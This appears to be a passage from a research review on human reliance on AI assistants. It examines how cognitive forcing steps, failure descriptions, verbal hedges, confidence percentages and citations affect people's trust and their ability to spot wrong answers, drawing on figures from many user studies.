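People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), though no more difficult. They trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but not significantly so. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition"), both ratings were significantly lower. Buçinca and colleagues warn that these people also benefited most, so forcing designs could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence that they benefited most is mixed. When the AI was wrong,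 only people with a high need for cognition significantly improved at choosing both the ingredient to remove and its replacement, but the two groups improved about equally at spotting the ingredient to remove.

Later work supports the approach only in part. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Giving an initial answer doesn't offer much protection by itself either. All the LSAT participants gave one, and those who received plain advice still followed most of the wrong advice.

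What people think about during the pause may matter more than the pause itself. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing before judging its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most and added no mental load. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, and asking both sets brought no further benefit. People rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a company relying on user ratings would have chosen the less effective set.

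### Describing where a system fails

Another older approach tells people how well the AI has done on the kind of case in front of them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested it in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) on three tasks: telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. They recruited 225 people, 25 for each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's answers, and some also saw descriptions of its weak spots.

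Each person judged 30 items in random order. The AI got 19 of 20 general items right. The other ten were five each of two kinds that it handled badly, getting 40% of one kind right and 20% of the other. For those ten items, people in the third group read a line such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

Adding descriptions did not significantly raise overall accuracy above that of the AI-only group on any of the three tasks, although on the reviews and the birds, only people with both the AI and the descriptions did significantly better than people working alone. The descriptions covered six kinds of item, and people who had them did significantly better than the AI-only group on just one, a pair of similar woodpeckers.

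The hotel reviews show that even precise information can be hard to use. The AI was right on only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer on those reviews would have been right 80% of the time. Yet the descriptions did not significantly change participants' accuracy on them. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. With the satellite images, there was little room for improvement because people working alone already got about 90% right.

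The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. The researchers could not measure how much extra time the descriptions took, because participants took too many breaks.

### Targeted information against general warnings

Blanchard and colleagues prefer telling users where an AI tends to fail over reminding them that it can. Their reasoning is sound, because people cannot know from a general warning which answers to check.

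However, there is little direct evidence. Of the 18 studies in the review's table, only the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues tested descriptions of failure. According to the review, these descriptions improved error detection and made reliance more appropriate across three domains. This overstates the results, which were significant for only one of six kinds of item. The review also cites work by Steyvers and colleagues, who matched the confidence expressed in a model's explanations to the model's actual confidence. That may help people too, but it is a different intervention from describing failures.

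The LSAT experiment comes closer to a direct comparison, because it tested a general disclaimer against highlights on particular words. The disclaimer did at least as well. This may be partly because the highlights measured how probable each word was, not whether the answer was correct. A model can give "since" and "because" similar probabilities when either would do, and give a very high probability to a wrong number. In the trial with medical students, ChatGPT's own notice had no detectable effect, but that trial had no correct answers to find.

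In a more recent experiment, showing uncertainty in finer detail did not solve the problem. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw no sign of uncertainty. Others saw a single bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or words shaded according to the model's uncertainty. Everyone could open links or search the web.

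| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 66% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 67% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | 65% |

Shading the words made people agree with the AI more, with no sign that this happened only when the AI was right. Highlighting had the opposite effect on the LSAT questions, where people had already committed to an answer. None of the differences in accuracy was significant.

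The step-by-step scores reduced checking. People who saw them opened a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no scores. The size of the drop in link-opening is uncertain because the paper's figures for it are not all consistent. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores to judge the answer instead of looking elsewhere. That would be reasonable if the scores were reliable, but the researchers note that such estimates are often overconfident when the answer is wrong.

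*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the passages without highlights. It also warns that methods that ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement between its replies as a sign of uncertainty will miss an error that appears in every reply.

### Could a working assistant provide it?

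*SpanUQ* shows that it is technically possible to estimate a model's uncertainty passage by passage. But the method requires access to the model's internal activity, which a hospital or airline that rents a closed model usually cannot see. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that organisations would adopt word-level highlighting.

To write descriptions of a model's failures, someone has to measure its errors by category, though they don't need access to the model's workings. This is feasible for an airline whose assistant answers a few hundred kinds of question, since staff could compare a sample of its replies on refunds and baggage with the official rules. It would be much harder for a general assistant that people ask about anything. The descriptions would also go out of date. Cabrera and colleagues propose issuing new ones whenever the model changes, which would mean repeating the measurements.

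Even an accurate warning that an AI is weak on a topic may not be a reason to reject its answer, because people may do worse on their own. Cabrera and colleagues ensured that the AI did badly on the items they flagged, but a good assistant might be right on, to use invented figures, 98% of ordinary questions and 85% of questions about drug doses. It would be more than seven times as likely to be wrong about a dose, yet most people would still do worse by guessing. A useful flag would prompt them to check the leaflet in the packet. Of the experiments that compared these designs, only the one by Villavicencio and colleagues recorded whether people looked anything up, and none of its three displays made them do so significantly more often.

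## Doubt stated in the answer itself

An assistant can also hedge by opening an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...". In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such phrases change what people do. They gave 404 American crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles. Participants could use any source they liked.

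One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers, including their links, from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For two of the three groups, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" in half the answers with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me that...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). They chose these answers at random, so an answer with doubt was no more likely to be wrong than one without.

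All three AI groups had first read a warning that the system's answers might be inaccurate even when they sounded convincing, so any effect of the stated doubt came on top of that warning. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group shown answers without stated doubt.

| | No doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the system | 81% | 75%* | 78% | 58%* |
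| Confidence in the system's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Said they searched the internet | 19% | 27% | 23% | 93%* |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73%* | 68% | 74%* |

When the system expressed doubt in the first person, this lowered users' agreement with it by six points and raised their accuracy by nine. People without AI did at least as well as any other group. Nearly all of them searched the internet, and the system was right only half the time, which helps explain the result.

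The evidence that doubt made people check answers is mixed. Kim and colleagues logged clicks on the system's links and asked people what they had based each answer on. Across the three AI groups, people opened a link on 31% to 35% of questions but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources on 64% to 72%, though some may have counted reading a link's title. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups, and people did not open links significantly more often when an answer expressed doubt. Ordinary searching did seem to increase, but only by people's own account. The first-person group said they had searched for 34% of the answers with doubt and 23% of those without. Better accuracy doesn't prove that people checked, because anyone who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is automatically right.

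In everyday conversations, too, users question hedged answers only slightly more than plain ones. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify what users wrote next in 368,644 exchanges with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The ratio of users who asked for evidence or confirmation to users who accepted the answer was 1.10 times as high when the answer contained words of doubt. If 10 users questioned a plain answer for every 100 who accepted it, 11 would question a hedged answer for every 100 who accepted it. The hedges were not randomly assigned, so they may be more common in answers to harder questions. The records also miss users who checked an answer elsewhere without mentioning it.

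### First-person and impersonal doubt

Kim and colleagues found significant effects for first-person doubt and mostly weaker, non-significant ones for impersonal doubt. This pattern does not prove that the two wordings differ. When the researchers compared them directly, they found a difference on only one measure, people's willingness to depend on the system. It averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person doubt, 3.36 with impersonal doubt and 3.25 with no expressed doubt.

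Comparing answers within each group reverses the order. Impersonal doubt cut agreement with an answer from 85% to 71%, a significant drop. First-person doubt cut it from 80% to 73%, which chance could explain. An exploratory analysis of how many people answered correctly suggests why the two comparisons disagree. (The paper gives both 92.2% and 92.9% for one of the figures.)

| | System right | System wrong |
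|---|---|---|
| Group that never saw doubt | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92–93% | 44% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83% | 48% |
| No AI | 78% | 65% |

When the system was wrong and expressed doubt, the first-person and impersonal groups did about equally well. When it was wrong and expressed no doubt, only the first-person group did better than people who never saw the system express doubt. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made that group warier of all the system's answers.

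Participants' written responses fit this reading. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the doubt to the system's own limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (52%, compared with 41% in the first-person group). Someone who thinks the question is hard has little reason to distrust the next answer. Kim and colleagues offer another explanation, that first-person statements engage people more, but that would predict the larger drop on the answers that expressed doubt. Neither explanation is secure, because the experiment had only four questions on which the system was wrong, and the researchers did not test whether wariness spread from one answer to the next.

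### How accurate people think a model is

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge which of a model's answers are right. The researchers showed 301 Americans 40 answers each from a language model and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some people saw answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and others saw answers from GPT-4o mini to trivia questions. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, a probability they calculated from the model's output and did not show to participants.

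Confidence is well calibrated when it matches the rate of being right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right (70%), and is 60% sure of another 50 and gets 30 right (60%). It is 20 points too confident about the first batch and exactly right about the second. Weighting each gap by the size of its batch gives the expected calibration error:

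(50/100) × |0.90 − 0.70| + (50/100) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

Good calibration alone doesn't help a user decide what to check. An assistant that gets 80 of 100 answers right and says "80% sure" every time has a calibration error of zero, but the user can't tell which 20 are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, using the AUC. This score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

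| | Model's internal confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUC, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

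With ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the models were right, most clearly on the multiple-choice questions. Part of this overestimate came from the choice of questions, which covered the whole range of model confidence and so included many hard ones. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so anyone who judged it by its usual performance would have overestimated its accuracy in the experiment. The choice of questions does not as easily explain why people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the model's internal confidence separated them fairly well.

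Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Across all three models, the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]". A hedge at the start of a long, fluent answer may therefore have less effect.

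The last column of the table comes from a second experiment. The researchers had the models explain each answer as if they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and showed people these explanations regardless of the model's real confidence. People gave higher estimates when the wording sounded more certain. The researchers then kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less and "sure" when it was above 75%.

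So nobody used an assistant whose wording matched its confidence throughout. Steyvers and colleagues also chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which somewhat inflates the result. Averaged over every cut-off they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's estimates but did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Most knew little about the subjects, and they had three other options to choose from. Kim's participants could more easily replace a doubtful answer because they could search the internet and had only one alternative.

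### Different readings of the same phrase

Matching words to probabilities assumes that people interpret the words the same way. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people answering trivia questions would rely on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those beginning "I am certain it's". Phrases in between were less predictable. The figure was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", though most English speakers would struggle to say how the two differ. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so chance may account for part of that gap.

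Even one reader's interpretation covers a range of confidence levels. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to give the lowest and highest confidence that a model seemed to have in each of 80 answers. The average range was 39% to 61% in English and 39% to 68% in Hindi. Some readers' ranges for the same phrase did not overlap.

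The languages differed most at the extremes. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest phrases than others did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest. With seven to ten people per language, a few unusual readers could have shifted these results. Some of the differences may also come from the phrases themselves, because a model wrote them separately in each language.

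Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, avoided part of this problem by testing the same people in two languages. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, and gave them hard geography questions in both that language and English. People saw only the opening words of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer.

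Whether a reply expressed confidence or doubt, people relied on it more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so they may see a hedge as weaker evidence that the speaker is unsure. GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese. When the researchers prompted it to express its confidence, 59% of its expressions were weak. A company that counted hedges would conclude that its Japanese users were well warned, even though those users were the most inclined to disregard the warnings.

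These results don't necessarily conflict with Terranova and colleagues' finding that Japanese speakers heard less confidence in strong phrases. Terranova and colleagues asked how sure the model seemed, while Rathi and colleagues asked whether people would act on the answer. People who hear more doubt in a reply may still be willing to use it.

### Do models hedge when they are wrong?

Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plain answers, which have no marker of confidence or doubt, even more than on strongly worded ones. People are therefore likely to rely on a wrong answer that has no hedge. The doubt in Kim's experiment was random, and a real assistant's hedges can do better only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

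In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues found that AI models hedged wrong answers more often than right ones, but that hedging was a weak sign of error. In May 2026, they put 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, without asking the models to say how sure they were. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of the answers without a hedge. The AUC, which measures how well hedging separated wrong answers from right ones, was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

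Each question also had a version with a crucial detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they had to guess the missing detail, and their error rate rose from 39% to 52%. Yet they hedged only 27% of their wrong answers, compared with 22% for the complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

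These figures may not apply to the leading commercial assistants. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and used the lowest reasoning settings available. But research on commercial models points to related problems. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that how five of them used expressions of uncertainty depended heavily on the subject and the conversation so far. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when people might most need the explanation.

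A model's words leave out much of the information in its internal confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that confidence signals from language models typically reach an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions, compared with 0.56 for spontaneous hedging. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that internal probabilities were better calibrated than verbal hedges, and that percentages the model stated when asked were the worst calibrated of the three.

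### When doubt costs users a right answer

Doubt can also lead people to reject correct answers. Kim and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared groups. When the system was right, 90% of the first-person group and 89% of the impersonal group answered correctly, about the same as the group that saw no doubt. But only half the answers those two groups saw expressed doubt. Within each group, doubt about a right answer reduced the share who answered correctly by 3 or 4 points in the first person and by 12 points in the impersonal form. Doubt about a wrong answer raised that share by 8 points in the first person and by 15 points in the impersonal form.

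The gains outweighed the losses because half the system's answers were wrong. Suppose a better assistant gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and hedges at the rates Sadi and colleagues found. It would express doubt in about 25 of its 100 wrong answers and 100 of its 900 right ones. If users reacted like those in Kim's study, first-person doubt would prevent about 2 wrong decisions and cause 3 or 4, while impersonal doubt would prevent about 4 and cause 12.

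To break even, this assistant would have to hedge its wrong answers three to four times as often as its right ones if it hedged in the first person, and about seven times as often if it used the impersonal form. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged wrong answers 2.2 times as often as right ones. The thresholds are rough because they rest on eight questions, and they would be lower where following a wrong answer did more harm than rejecting a right one.

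An assistant's internal confidence scores might be good enough to meet the lower threshold. With an AUC of 0.80, and assuming the scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, the assistant could hedge 46% of its wrong answers while hedging only 10% of its right ones, a ratio of 4.6.

Withholding doubtful answers would hurt users much more than hedging them. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a model that cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding the answers it is least sure of must also discard more than half of its correct answers. Users can still see a hedged answer, and in Kim's experiment most people who saw a correct answer with doubt attached still got the question right.

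## Confidence labels, percentages and source labels shown to 5,151 people

An assistant could show how sure it is with a label or percentage beside the answer, instead of putting its doubt into words. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied these confidence indicators and labels showing sources through interviews, a survey and a large experiment. Four of the six authors worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot, when they did the research, and the other two are at the University of Copenhagen.

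### Four meanings of "85% confident"

In March 2025, the researchers interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. Participants saw mock-ups of a chatbot discussing a medicine's side effects, first with high confidence and then with low. In one version, the confidence indicators read 85% and 30%. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant, and several switched between meanings during the interview.

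Some people took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. If so, someone who receives 20 answers marked 85% should expect about three to be wrong, without knowing which. Whether to check an answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so a drug dose is worth looking up but a film's running time probably isn't.

Others took the percentage as the share of the answer that was accurate. Under that reading, all 20 answers would contain errors, and a quick check would usually miss them. If an answer made 20 statements and three were wrong, a reader who checked one at random would pick a correct statement 85% of the time.

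A third reading was that the percentage showed how closely the answer followed its source. An answer can perfectly match an unreliable web page, so a reader who understands the number this way still needs to judge whether the page is reliable.

The last reading gives people no reason to check the answer themselves. One participant assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Warren and colleagues expect these people to check less than those who read the number as a probability. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it, and eight young people are too few to show how common each reading is.

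The number may not come from a check of the answer. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment on medical questions, the score for the whole answer was a percentage the model generated when prompted. Such scores can still be informative. In *VIALS* (2026), a test of how well models interpret life-science images, nine models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For seven of them, answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest. The other two gave too few low ratings for a comparison.

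*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends expressing confidence as a suggested action where possible. "Check the dose on the packet" would avoid the problem, because readers can follow it without having to interpret a confidence level.

### How people say they check

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. They report that 94.7% verified answers some of the time, 3.9% never did, and 1.4% always did.

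The 94.7% figure is based on a low bar for verification. The questionnaire listed seven ways of checking answers, such as looking for more information online or talking to a friend, and people reported how often they used each one, not how often they checked answers overall. Someone who occasionally asked a friend and did nothing else would presumably be included in the 94.7%.

The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the AI's sources and seeing what other people had said online. Asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common. Yet 79% said it would be important to know when the AI was not confident about a health question. People may value this information when a researcher mentions it but not think to ask for it, or they may doubt that the AI's rating would be useful.

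Surveys that ask about checking more directly get lower figures. In one by the security company F-Secure (2026), 29.9% said they regularly checked chatbot answers, 34.6% only sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) asked people in six countries who had recently seen AI-generated search answers how often they clicked the links. A third said always or often, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never. The report cautions that people may not do what they say.

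Even people who truthfully report clicking through to sources may not be doing so to check the answer. The Reuters Institute found that 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they clicked through always or often, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people clicked mainly because they were suspicious, those who distrusted the answers should have clicked more, so many were probably just reading further. Some, though, may have come to trust the answers because the sources supported them.

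In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past 30 days. This includes 27% who said it happened rarely and about 53% who said it happened at least sometimes. People could report only the errors they had noticed, so the 19% who reported none may have received accurate answers or may have missed the mistakes. Almost all respondents (95.4%) were at least somewhat confident in their ability to judge a chatbot's accuracy.

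### Right and wrong answers that looked alike

The experiment, run in June 2025, suggests that this confidence is often misplaced. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly one screenshot of a chatbot conversation, which they had to study for at least 30 seconds. The user in the screenshot asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2 kg block accelerates when pushed with a force of 4 newtons, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure.

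The researchers randomly chose whether the answer was right. The wrong answers told people to water the plant every day and put it in direct sunlight, multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing it, or gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.

They also randomly chose what accompanied the answer:

- nothing
- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
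- a confidence percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons representing sources
- source icons with a sentence of reassurance or doubt, such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check

Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The first row of the table covers everyone, and the other two cover the roughly 4,100 people who saw an indication of high or low confidence.

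| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer and wrong answer | 3.78 and 3.63 | 0.15 |
| High confidence and low confidence | 3.77 and 3.62 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics and medicine | 3.75 and 3.60 | 0.15 |

A difference of 0.15 is equivalent to 15 people in every 100 giving a rating one point higher while the other 85 keep theirs the same. Individual ratings varied far more than that. A randomly chosen person who saw high confidence would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw low confidence only about 55 times in 100, counting ties as half. Because the sample was so large, even these small differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

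People understandably struggled to spot the errors. Someone who has never taken labetalol has little reason to believe 100 mg over 500 mg, and both versions of the answer gave the dose in the same assured tone and ended by recommending a healthcare professional. The confidence indicator gave people another clue, but they had never seen this chatbot before and had no evidence that it was more often right when it was more confident.

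The low-confidence indicator was as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one, so it carried no information about accuracy. The experiment therefore measured how far people believe an indicator on first sight, and could not show whether an accurate one would help them. The indicator changed ratings of right and wrong answers by about the same amount, so a rough estimate can be made by adding its effect to the effect of the answer being right or wrong. If every right answer had carried high confidence and every wrong answer low confidence, the average ratings would have been about 3.85 and 3.54. On the researchers' scale, 3 means partially accurate and 4 means mostly accurate, so even with a perfect indicator, people would have rated wrong answers about halfway between partially and mostly accurate.

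The type of indicator made little difference. Before learning whether the answer was right, people trusted the chatbot slightly more with a confidence label or source icons than with a percentage, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. The paper reports no significant difference between any indicator and having none, but this comparison combined the high and low versions of each confidence indicator. If high versions raised trust and low versions reduced it, the two effects could have cancelled out.

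People were more sceptical of the medical answers whatever the confidence indicator showed. Warren and colleagues also suggest that the indicators were less effective on the medical question, but their analysis of accuracy ratings does not support this, because the effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly between topics.

Nobody in the experiment had to act on an answer, so it is hard to say what a change of 0.15 points would mean in practice. It might persuade already hesitant people to look up the dose, or it might change nothing. Participants also could not open a source to check the answer, because the source icons were only pictures.

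Villavicencio and colleagues did record decisions, but had only 48 people in each group. With no score, people agreed with 83% of the AI's right answers and 52% of its wrong ones. With a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, they agreed with 77% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. The differences between the groups were not significant, and there was no sign that the score helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

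### When people learn whether the answer was right

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the chatbot had been correct and asked them to rate it again. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points on a five-point scale when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points when it was wrong. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference.

A confidence indicator gives readers a clue about whether an answer is right, so one would expect its effect to disappear once they know the correct answer. The disappearance is not evidence that indicators are useless. In ordinary use, people aren't shown the correct answer afterwards, so the first set of ratings is a better guide to how they would respond to an indicator.

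Without that announcement, people may not learn which assistants deserve their trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was either right or wrong about all of the first four. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer the student had been very confident about.

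| | Assistant had been right | Assistant had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student learned the correct answer each time | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Student received no feedback | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Students who received feedback were far less likely to be persuaded by an assistant with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no significant difference. The 67% also shows a danger of learning from experience, since a run of good answers made students more willing to give up a correct answer for a wrong one.

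People can also fail to notice when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that only 26% of people who worked with an overconfident AI recognised this. The rate of misuse, meaning over-reliance on the AI, was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with a well-calibrated one.

### The cost of a confident error

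People who discover an error may resent it more if the answer was shown with high confidence. One interviewee told Warren and colleagues that such an error would make them "very mad" and probably stop them using AI. Another thought a low-confidence warning would make an error easier to accept.

The effect in the experiment was in the same direction, but small. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 after low-confidence ones, and the difference depended on whether the answer was right. Warren and colleagues do not give the separate averages in their text, but their test statistics imply that a wrong answer lowered trust by roughly 0.2 points more when it came with high confidence than with low. That is much smaller than the average drop of 1.42 points after a wrong answer.

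A larger fall in trust also does not prove that people punished the chatbot for its confidence. The result would be the same if high confidence had initially raised trust by 0.2 points and trust had then fallen to the same low level for everyone who saw a wrong answer. Comparing the final level of trust after confident and hesitant errors would help tell these explanations apart, but the paper's analysis of final trust does not separate high confidence from low.

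*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence, because its participants had money at stake and used the same AI repeatedly. A simulated AI answered 60 invented questions and showed its confidence in each answer. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the result. The AI's confidence was usually a good guide, but after ten questions one group saw five wrong answers in a row, each shown with at least 70% confidence. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such run, and correctly judged whether the AI was right 78% of the time, compared with 89%.

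In a further test, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors. One error had no significant effect on bets, but three did. After five, people still bet less than the comparison group in the last 20 questions (5.3 cents against 6.8), although by then they were almost as good at judging when the AI was right (90% against 92%).

Warren and colleagues conclude that it may be better for an indicator to err on the side of low confidence, but the betting game gives a reason to hesitate. Another group saw five right answers with confidence of 40% or less, and their bets, which reflected their trust, fell much less than those of people who saw confident errors. Afterwards, though, they earned about 4.2 cents per question, close to the 4.0 cents earned by the group that saw confident errors and well below the 5.2 cents earned by people who saw neither.

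Outside experiments, people rarely seem to stop using chatbots after one bad answer. After the wrong answer in Warren's experiment, people rated their likelihood of using the chatbot at an average of 1.76 out of 5, where 1 means "not at all likely" and 2 "somewhat likely". But that was the only answer they had seen from it. In the survey, most people had noticed an error in the past month and were still regular users, although the survey excluded anyone who had stopped using chatbots altogether. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how encountering AI errors had affected them. Their trust was unchanged in 49% of cases, slightly lower in 20% and much lower in 31%. Many described trusting AI for some purposes and not others, and one put their trust at 100% when a mistake wouldn't matter and 70–80% when the answer had to be correct.

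## Citations that raise trust and are seldom checked

Readers can usually open a working assistant's citations, unlike the source icons in Warren's experiment. Seeing a citation may make them trust the answer more, and opening it may help them catch an error if they compare the page with the answer. The two effects need separate evidence, because links that people trust but never open would make wrong answers more convincing without making them easier to spot.

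### Citations borrowed from other people's questions

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people asked a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no citations, one or five. Some people got links from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer, while others got links picked at random from earlier participants' questions. The citations appeared as small numerals that showed a web address when the pointer moved over them.

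| Citations per answer | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

The first citation raised trust by 0.37 points. The other four added 0.07, which chance could easily explain. Both gains are small compared with the variation in individual ratings, which had a standard deviation of more than two points.

The analysis also appears to treat all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. Some people rate everything highly, so ten ratings from one person carry less information than ten from different people. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3 (a hypothetical but plausible figure), ten of them would carry less information than three independent ratings. After correcting for this, the gain from citations would probably still be statistically significant, but the gap between relevant and random citations would not.

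Ding and colleagues state that citations raised trust even when they were random. Their data suggest this but don't establish it. In their regression, random citations earned 0.27 points less trust than relevant ones. Combining this with their estimate for citations in general puts random citations about 0.13 points above no citations, while working back from the averages in their table gives about 0.25. The paper doesn't test whether either difference is significant. It directly tests random citations against no citations only for answers whose random citations people had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, and chance could explain the difference (p = 0.38). But people tended to check answers they trusted less, so this test is weak evidence about the many random citations that nobody checked.

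It is also unclear how random citations could have lowered trust by 0.27 points, since participants had to move the pointer over a link to see that it was irrelevant, and they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Those answers could account for the whole gap only if trust in them had fallen by almost three points, which is not possible given the average of 7.55. Much of the gap may reflect which people were in which group.

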